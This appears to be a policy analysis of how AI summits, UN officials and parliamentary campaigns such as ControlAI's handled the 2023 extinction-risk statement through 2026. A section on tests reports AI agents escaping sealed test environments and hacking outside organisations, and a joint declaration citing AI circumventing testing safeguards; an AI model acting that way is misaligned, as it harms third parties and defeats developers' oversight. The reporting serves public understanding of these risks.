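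Negotiators also weakened the passage on earlier summits. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, reported that an early draft committed the signatories to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments. In the final text, the signatories only noted those commitments. Negotiators also removed a reference to the work of the network of AI safety institutes. The cuts went beyond safety to human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance, according to Hersey (2025), *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*.

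Commentators who compared the summits agreed that the emphasis had moved but disagreed about whether this was good. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations had to present their work on security threats in hotels around the city, and discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought the summit a missed opportunity for other reasons but called the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats "welcome". An analysis carried by eTrade for all called the shift "a leap forward" from speculative long-term risks to immediate, tangible ones.

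The Bletchley Declaration never used the word "existential", so governments had signed up to less of that rhetoric than these critics suggest. Sunak's speech and the atmosphere of the summit fit their description better. The Paris signatories also put little in place of the distant risks. They promised to study the effects on jobs and to "keep addressing" false information. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both complained that present harms had received little attention, and they seem to be right about the wording of the statement.

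CSIS called the Paris statement the most inclusive of the series, but its comparison undercounted Seoul. It used the 11 signatories of the leaders' text and left out the 28 on the ministers' list. Paris still had about twice as many signatories as either the Seoul ministers' statement or the Bletchley Declaration, so the conclusion stands, but the increase was smaller than CSIS's comparison made it appear.

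### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government gave no official reason, the Law Gazette noted. According to CSIS, the government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a report in *The Times* during the summit that the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN.

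If that report is accurate, it is rare direct evidence of a government trying to keep the vocabulary of the 2023 statement out of a joint text. But it doesn't explain why the words were missing, because the draft of 30 January already left out existential risk, as the French organisers seem to have wanted. The final version kept the references to the UN and the environment, which the United States had reportedly also wanted removed, and the United States didn't sign.

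Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's general view in a speech on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He opened by saying he would talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of an earlier conference. He later said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

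Vance did not mention extinction. He said AI promised a new industrial revolution "on par with the invention of the steam engine", comparing it to something that had made Britain and America rich rather than to the dangers governments try to prevent, as the 2023 signatories had done.

Vance said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from firms that already dominated the market. When such a firm asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the firm. He treated the developers' requests as a reason for suspicion, whereas Sunak had used their warnings in October 2023 as a reason for governments to act. Left-leaning critics in Britain had made a similar complaint in 2023, though they wanted more regulation of present harms and Vance wanted less regulation altogether.

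The argument has some force against a licensing scheme that only rich companies could afford, but less against the warning itself. A company may profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, and many signatories of the 2023 statement were professors.

Vance left some room for safety. He recalled holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones, and described AI as one of the "things that could be conceived of as dangerous". He promised to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". These remarks are about who holds the technology, and he said nothing about systems that nobody controls.

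Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite of the American one. Twycross (2025), a minister replying to a question from the House of Lords, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". On this account, Britain stayed out because the statement contained too little about danger, though it meant danger to national security, which is narrower than the danger to humanity that Sunak had talked about.

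Not everyone believed this. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" was the word Vance had chosen. Before the summit, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute had told Transformer that Britain should strongly consider refusing to sign if the Americans refused.

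The text did give Britain something to object to. A note on Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That restriction did not have to exclude terrorism, since the Seoul ministers had discussed chemical and biological weapons when writing about commercial and public models. Peter Kyle, by then Britain's Technology Secretary, used stronger language than anything the summits had agreed since Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs". Britain's concern was probably real, though it was also convenient to join Washington in not signing.

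### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit on 18 and 19 February 2026. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) described it as the first of the series in the Global South. The headline paired the declaration with a "$200 billion boost". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks with India's interest in AI's effects on development, and summed up the theme as people, planet and progress.

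The number of endorsements kept rising after the meeting. The Week reported 88 on 21 February, and three days later Telangana Today's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91. The Indian embassy's list of 89 includes the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Iran and Israel.

The declaration they endorsed requires very little of them. It has sections on access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency, and most of them end by taking note of a charter, a platform or a set of principles. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. None of the sentences about these initiatives commits a government to spend money, pass a law or meet a deadline.

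The 2026 declaration keeps one phrase from Bletchley, "deepening our understanding". In 2023 the governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of potentially catastrophic risks, and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters may have reused the words deliberately, or the phrase may be common in such documents. The 2026 wording refers to "security aspects" instead of risks, omits the actions to address them, and no longer calls the work urgent.

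The same section recognises the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. "Security in AI systems" could mean protecting a model from hackers, and nothing nearby suggests that it refers to harm the model might do to people. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, has nearly identical wording, so the governments had settled this language more than a week before they met.

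Britain's signature in New Delhi fits a little awkwardly with its explanation for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi text contains less on global governance than the Paris statement and doesn't mention national security. British ministers may have decided that the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" was enough, or that staying out twice would do too much harm. The simplest explanation is that the United States signed this time.

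### A new host, or too many signatories?

The number of signatories may partly explain the milder language, since a text must suit everyone who signs it. The two texts with the most signatories do have the least substance on risk. At Seoul, however, 11 signatories agreed on a declaration with no alarming terms, and a day later 28 agreed on the most detailed account of dangerous capabilities in the series. The leaders may have deliberately left the detail to their ministers, which would make Seoul a weak counterexample, but the ministers' text still shows that a text with nearly as many signatories as Bletchley's can be precise.

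The Paris drafts suggest that consensus played a more limited role. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU members discussed versions on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written comments before the Commission submitted the final text on 4 February. Such bargaining could easily have changed "monitoring" to "note", but it is less likely to have decided what the summit was about, since by 19 November 2024 the Commission was already preparing to negotiate statements for a summit that France had named and designed.

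The New Delhi declaration is better evidence for the consensus explanation. It doesn't mention existential risk, the UN or diversity, or use the word "environment", and these omissions cover most of what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. It also includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", which suits both Beijing and Washington. The organisers seem to have left out a great deal to find wording that every large power could accept, though no published record of the negotiations confirms this.

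The change of host better explains the wording of the Paris text. Macron was president of France throughout. His government signed a text containing "catastrophic" when Britain was host and one containing "severe" when South Korea and Britain were joint chairs, then led a summit whose text contained neither word. India signed all three texts under the same prime minister, Narendra Modi, before writing its own. In both cases, the wording changed when the same government took over the drafting. This doesn't prove that either country had stopped worrying about catastrophe. A government may agree to another's warning out of courtesy and see no reason to repeat it at its own event. Hersey reported that Modi, who co-chaired the Paris summit, acknowledged there that some people feared machines more intelligent than humans, and answered that "no one holds the key to our collective future" except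 humans.

The change of government that mattered most was in the United States. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. His administration had little time to shape the French agenda, but the change helps explain who refused to sign, and perhaps what India left out a year later. Britain also changed government, in July 2024, though judging by Kyle's remark, the new ministers kept some of the old vocabulary.

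Neither explanation accounts for von der Leyen's speech in Paris. She held the same office as when she read out the extinction statement in Strasbourg, she wasn't the host, and she didn't need another government to approve her words. According to CSIS, she too chose action and optimism. She called leadership in AI "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion in European funds on top of €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. Hersey thought that national competition had replaced protection against global risks as the subject of the summits, and von der Leyen's speech supports that view better than any of the communiqués.

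## Parliamentary campaigns that reused the statement's wording

While negotiators in Paris and New Delhi left catastrophe out of their declarations, individual legislators, mostly in Britain, brought the 2023 statement's wording back into politics. Much of this was the work of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people across nearly all mental work). Its staff brief legislators individually about the risk of extinction and ask them to publicly support a short text.

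Legislators' signatures on such a text mainly show what they were willing to say in public. The organisers of the 2023 statement had also hoped to change this, but a signature does not bind a government, commit public money or change the law. In Britain, ministers control most of the parliamentary time that a bill needs.

### What the supporters signed

The British text on ControlAI's website has three short paragraphs. The first reports the view of Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This quotes the first 12 words of the 2023 statement and omits the other ten, which mention pandemics and nuclear war. The reference to Nobel Prize winners is new, because Hinton and Hassabis won their prizes in 2024, more than a year after signing the statement.

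Cutting the comparison with nuclear war leaves readers unable to tell how high a priority the experts had in mind. It also lets MPs sign without having to defend that comparison, which probably made them easier to recruit.

The second paragraph of ControlAI's statement praises specialised AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The 2023 statement proposed no remedy, but ControlAI's third paragraph adds a fairly mild one, asking Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Labour had made that promise before it took office, so a Labour MP could sign without rebelling against the party.

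The supporters make their own claims only about security and regulation. They attribute the claim about extinction to other people, so an MP could sign while privately thinking it far-fetched, much as Schneier had signed the original. Sobel, a Labour MP and supporter, accurately wrote in a July 2026 article that the coalition's members recognised superintelligence as "a global and national security threat".

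ControlAI used stronger language in its Canadian text, where it wrote that the same kinds of experts "have warned that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This repeats an exaggeration that the Center for AI Safety and the press began in May 2023. ControlAI doesn't explain in the text whether AI is on par with nuclear war in its likelihood or in the number of people it could kill. Nuclear war is also an odd measure for extinction, since it could kill billions and still leave survivors.

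| | 2023 statement | British text | Canadian and German texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Reducing the risk should be a global priority | The same 12 words | AI "poses an extinction risk" |
| Nuclear war | "Alongside" | Left out | "On par with" |
| Pandemics | "Alongside" | Left out | Left out |
| Demand | None | Binding regulation of the most powerful systems | An international ban on superintelligence |

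The German text is nearly identical to the Canadian one. One copy on ControlAI's website refers to protecting Germans but then includes the demand that "Canada should negotiate" the ban. It lists only one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, so it is better evidence of the campaign's ambitions than of German opinion. By August 2026, ControlAI had also put the "on par" wording in the headline of its home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

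### How the campaign grew

ControlAI says its British briefings began in November 2024, while an assessment that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum dates the first outreach to December. About three full-time advisers wrote to parliamentarians they had never met, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked for their signatures. They then encouraged supporters to speak in public and act in Parliament.

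The campaign had more than 100 supporters by December 2025. In his March 2026 report on the group's work, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, put the number at more than 110 by January (Andrea, 2026), and the assessment's count was 125 on 5 May. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave "more than 125". Recruitment may have slowed, or Ahmed may have used an old figure.

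Only 93 of the 125 supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. These totals come from ControlAI, but the group publishes its supporters' names, so outsiders can check them.

ControlAI says that about 48.5% of the politicians it briefed signed, excluding existing supporters, but outsiders cannot easily check this figure. It had held a little over 160 meetings. If each was with a new politician, that rate would give about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so must have come another way, such as by email.

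The assessment is not independent in the usual sense, because its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all this and invited criticism.

ControlAI's campaign was compared with eight other British campaigns, varied in size, method and subject, on recruitment speed, staff numbers and starting advantages. It was judged to be among the fastest and most resource-efficient. The figures for Zero Hour, a climate campaign, support that conclusion. Zero Hour signed up 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with 94 a year for ControlAI.

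ControlAI gained support more slowly than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership. The People's Pledge persuaded 87 MPs in about twelve months, while ControlAI had roughly 46 after sixteen. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a cause that 61% of the public already supported. ControlAI's result is still impressive because hardly anyone in Parliament was discussing superintelligence when it began.

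The assessment's claim that ControlAI had reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians looks wrong. The 125 supporters include members of the devolved legislatures, but the percentage implies a total of roughly 1,400, which is about the size of the two Westminster houses alone. Counting only Westminster supporters, the figure would be about 6.6%.

More seriously, the method can't show what the briefings caused, because there was no comparable group of unbriefed legislators and AI was constantly in the news for other reasons. Signatures also don't measure influence on policy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion and ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's work had not resulted in a law by May 2026.

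The assessment also counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The two figures aren't directly comparable because ControlAI mostly targeted backbenchers, but ministers decide what the government will legislate.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

ControlAI says its work led to two Lords debates in January 2026, and the official record partly supports this. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first, on 8 January, by thanking the group for its help with his speech. He then quoted the 2023 statement, cutting it at the same point as ControlAI does and attributing it to almost the same list of people. But Fairfax might well have asked for a debate without ControlAI. He said that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties and had raised it again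 two years earlier, and the debate was prompted by a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might evade human control.

He thought the experts had been too modest, and said that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the global priority", where the signatories had written "a global priority". Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park read out all 22 words, named Altman and Hinton as signatories, and distinguished the statement from the March 2023 letter that had called for a pause. He said the experts had signed "recently", although they had signed more than two and a half years earlier. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick mentioned the three company heads who had signed and thanked ControlAI for its briefings.

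Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity". Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not use the word "extinction". He said MI5's warning had been about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He accepted that advanced AI mattered for national security and that rapid progress could have "transformative impacts on society". He also mentioned up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems controllable. He ended by saying that the true danger was "failing to think enough", without accepting or rejecting Fairfax's request.

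Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium on superintelligence. The speakers relied mostly on warnings newer than the 2023 statement, including an essay by Amodei and a public call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Hansard. Several agreed that the danger was real but opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable, and Lord Markham worried that Western countries would restrict themselves while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

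Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee made the most direct request, asking the government to officially recognise "extinction risk from superintelligent AI" and treat it as a national security priority. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that AI had to remain "secure and controllable", and that the government's AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control. She would not speculate about legislation. She closed by arguing that leading the world in developing and deploying AI would keep Britain "safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, interpreted this argument as a way to dismiss the moratorium.

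Lloyd did not mention extinction, even though the Institute's December report, which Hunt quoted, had described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

An MP opening a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign separate from ControlAI, for their help, according to Hansard (2025).

### How other ministers answered

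Ministers gave similar replies outside the two debates:

| Date | Minister | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Lloyd | The possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" |
| 3 February 2026 | Leong | AI that exceeded human abilities would significantly affect the economy and national security |
| 5 March 2026 | Kanishka Narayan | Many experts take possible loss of control seriously |
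| 20 May 2026 | Narayan | Existing regulation and the AI Security Institute |
| 9 September 2026 | Andy Burnham, Prime Minister | AI "poses risks to our national security" |

The December reply, a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), came closest to treating superintelligence itself as a serious prospect. In it, Leong answered Baroness Berger, a ControlAI supporter, who had asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect Britain.

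In his March answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan reported what experts think without saying whether he agreed. The first paragraph of ControlAI's British text has the same structure. In May an MP told him that advanced AI could pose "existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats", a fairly close paraphrase of the 2023 statement. According to Hansard, he responded with a list of regulations and did not address the comparison.

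AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader asked Burnham about an AI company withholding a model from British testers, an easier subject than extinction. Earlier that day, an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Fairfax, Foster and the MP who questioned Narayan all invited the government to adopt the warning. The three ministers neither accepted nor rejected it, and spoke of security and control instead of extinction. Accepting the warning would have made it harder to explain why there was no law on powerful models, and rejecting it would have been awkward because the government's own institute was studying loss of control.

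Ministers seem to find the warning easier to endorse after they leave office. Viscount Camrose was minister for AI under Sunak, whose government declined to legislate, and later supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote for RUSI that superintelligent AI was a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war", which goes well beyond the text he had signed for ControlAI.

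### From regulation to a ban

On 18 March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to human life or disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also require a report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. The House had not considered the amendment by early May.

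ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Canadian text opens with the same definition, and Foster had used part of it in the Lords in January. The campaign was now supplying legislators with its own terms alongside those of the 2023 signatories, and its terms suit a security bill better than "extinction" does.

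Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the Commons. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban the development of systems able to cause serious damage to British security by subverting or displacing human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a global ban. In his speech, Sobel argued for the bill on grounds of sovereignty, describing superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urging colleagues to "take back control", a slogan from the Brexit referendum.

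Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This was fewer than the 93 Westminster supporters in May, perhaps because some who wanted regulation did not want a ban, or because ControlAI had less time to collect signatures.

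This time the government rejected a ban, saying it was not the "right approach", though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, noted that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Ministers still did not say whether they believed the warning. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, so Sobel's had little chance of passing.

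### Canada and the United States

One ControlAI employee did most of the campaign work in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 legislators since July 2025, including over 100 MPs and over 20 senators. ControlAI published the Canadian text in June 2026, and more than 40 parliamentarians supported it by late November.

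That is about three supporters for every ten legislators briefed, a lower rate than in Britain. The Canadian text contains a stronger claim and a demand for a ban, which may have put some legislators off. It had also been public for only five months. The total may include people who did not sign individually, since Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. Other supporters include the Liberals Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, and several Conservatives.

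Miotti also says ControlAI's briefings led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, though this is ControlAI's own claim. He and Ishual testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group that warns about extinction. Their testimony is on the official record, but it is not a statement by Parliament.

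Ted Lieu's signature from May 2023 is still the clearest American endorsement of the 2023 statement. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk when ControlAI began its campaign. ControlAI has had little more than one full-time employee in Washington, a smaller presence than in London. In about nine months, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

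The strongest proposal in Congress borrows less of the statement's wording. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". This comes much closer to describing extinction than the definitions in Sobel's bill and amendment. But Sanders explained the bill in terms of machines acting "independently of human control" and did not cite the 2023 signatories, so it is weak evidence that lawmakers were repeating the statement.

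ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and Sanders announced his bill two weeks after Sobel's. The two bills may have a common origin, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions wider calls from industry and government for a pause.

The American bill does bring back nuclear weapons, but as a comparison for its penalties. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likens to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The sponsors would thus treat building superintelligence as a similarly serious crime, but they face a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on far milder rules.

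## Leaders' speeches and joint declarations, June to December 2026

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, in June 2026 and agreed one paragraph about AI, most of it addressed to their finance ministers. Over the following months, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, and heads of AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown. By 10 November, nine governments and nine companies had signed a declaration that listed "loss of control" among the risks they wanted to reduce. None of the five summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi had used that phrase.

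### One paragraph at Evian

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects including cancer, Ebola, critical minerals, migrant smuggling and children's safety online. Macron, the host, listed them at his closing press conference, and none of the titles in the transcript, *G7* (Macron, 2026), mentions AI. The leaders discussed AI in their statement on economic growth, which the Prime Minister of Canada also released. In it, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss "emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including its effects on banking, productivity and jobs. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier AI "as appropriate", a qualification that governments had often used at Bletchley.

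"Potential risks" is a very mild description of danger. The choice of finance ministers also narrows the range of risks, because they can prepare for bank failures and unemployment but have no special knowledge of how to keep an AI system under control. In fairness, the drafters were writing about growth.

The leaders were less guarded at a working lunch on 17 June with the heads of a dozen technology companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae spoke there of "the serious risks posed by frontier AI". She also mentioned cyber security for banks, telecoms and electricity, so she was probably thinking of attacks on infrastructure. Macron told reporters afterwards that governments had to regulate frontier models better,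 to stop them "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes" or of people who threatened cyber security. In this version of the warning, the danger comes from somebody getting hold of a model, and Macron did not describe a model acting by itself.

Much of the talk at Evian was about who could use the best models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them, citing national security, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. A Reuters report in News Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), describes the order as a block on access by foreign nationals. Either way, America's allies had learned that Washington could cut them off. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for chosen countries or companies. Von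 der Leyen, who had read out the extinction statement in 2023, said at the lunch that Europe's use of the best models was in the interest of both sides.

Macron said that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for AI, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work. Bitter also quotes an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". Those words are not in the growth statement but may come from the statement on children's safety online, since politicians often use "algorithmic systems" for the software that selects what people see on social media. If so, the agreement had less to do with frontier AI than Bitter implies.

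The UN's scientific panel on AI gave a stronger warning that same month. It warned that malicious people could use AI to "cause catastrophic harm" and that AI could also do so "on its own", according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a timeline from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Von der Leyen and Sunak had asked for this kind of panel in 2023. Its warning used the word "catastrophic", as the Bletchley Declaration had, and included the possibility Macron had left out, that AI could cause such harm on its own.

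### The tests that went wrong

AI companies test whether a model can hack by giving it a target inside a sealed computer environment, which is supposed to keep the model off the internet. The model runs as an agent, meaning it chooses and carries out a long series of steps with little or no human help.

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report of 23 July, described OpenAI's disclosure that a system trained to probe for digital weaknesses had escaped human control and hacked another company on its own. Some people saw the episode as a "warning shot".

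Anthropic responded by searching its records for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic seems to have learned of them months later, and only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

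The episodes didn't fit the language governments had been using since 2023. No terrorist or hostile state had obtained a model, and the systems were still held by their developers, who were running the tests to find out how dangerous they were. There were three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, and the hacking of a company is far less serious than human extinction.

### Guterres and "runaway" AI

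In early July, before either company's disclosure, Guterres opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that an experiment was under way on whole societies without their consent. The word "runaway" referred to the pace of development.

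By 16 September Guterres was applying the word "existential" to AI itself. At a briefing before the General Assembly's annual week of speeches, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". UN News reported this and said he had spent nearly half his remarks on AI, in an article that Global Issues republished as *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

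In June 2023 Guterres attributed the phrase "existential threat to humanity" to scientists and experts, and put the threat "on a par with" nuclear war. He gave his own warning that year, about a "monster that nobody will be able to control", only when a reporter pressed him. In 2026 he named the threat himself in his opening remarks and cited nobody.

The comparison was weaker than before, though. Nuclear war could kill billions of people. Inequality ruins lives and can bring down governments, but it is hard to see how it could cause human extinction, so "existential" must have a looser meaning when it covers all three threats. Harris had used the word in a similarly loose way in London in 2023. A listener could reasonably conclude that Guterres now took AI more seriously, or that he had only added it to the UN's standing list of great problems. He gave AI almost half the briefing, which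 makes the second reading less likely.

His view of pauses had hardly changed since 2023, when he doubted that one would solve anything. He now argued that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries observed them, and that the world had to avoid "a race to the bottom on AI safety". He asked for guardrails to make AI "safe, transparent and accountable", wording that would have fit any of the milder summit declarations.

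Nine days earlier, on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked, as Raja (2026) reported in *UN*. He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety "before it is too late". His wording was closer to what the signatories of the 2023 statement meant, because he described a possible risk to all of humanity, while Guterres described an existing threat.

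### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, the day before the speeches began, a group of governments published joint demands in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first two signatories listed are Norway's Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's President, Alexander Stubb.

The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether one counts names or countries. Finland's list of 21 September has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is von der Leyen, so it covers 20 countries and the European Commission. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the text was open to further endorsements, or the later count may include Finland twice.

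The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Britain did not sign even though Burnham had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all based in countries that had not signed, so the signatories were mostly making demands of companies that other governments regulate.

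#### How the leaders described the danger

The leaders began with AI's benefits, as governments had at every summit since Bletchley, and then wrote that frontier AI posed "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". As evidence, they wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They were plainly referring to the summer's incidents, although they named no company.

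Earlier declarations had described what AI might do one day, but in this one governments jointly cited incidents in which AI had already done something. Because the companies themselves had disclosed these incidents, a sceptical minister could hardly dismiss them as science fiction, as they could a forecast of extinction.

They then appealed to authority, as Sunak and von der Leyen had in 2023. "Leading scientists and executives", they wrote, were warning that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". Scientists and executives also signed the 2023 statement, but their use of the present tense points to newer warnings, and the concern is now the speed of development rather than human extinction. The passage is better treated as a familiar way of arguing than as an echo of the 2023 statement.

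The executives had also become bolder since 2023, when they signed a statement that proposed no remedy. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, citing AI that improves itself and a possible loss of control. The governments took up the executives' worry about the pace of AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down.

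The leaders' clearest principle was that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they didn't say what would happen if it did not. They mentioned that AI systems had broken into computers and that things were moving fast, so someone reading only this text might think cyber security was the whole problem.

#### What they asked for

They addressed a request to each of three groups:

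- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries everywhere have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution".

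"Mandatory" is a puzzling word in a request to companies, because only a government can make testing compulsory, and the leaders didn't say they would pass laws to do so. One press account nevertheless described the Call as urging "binding safety measures". Some signatories may have meant that, and others may have been content with a firm promise from the industry.

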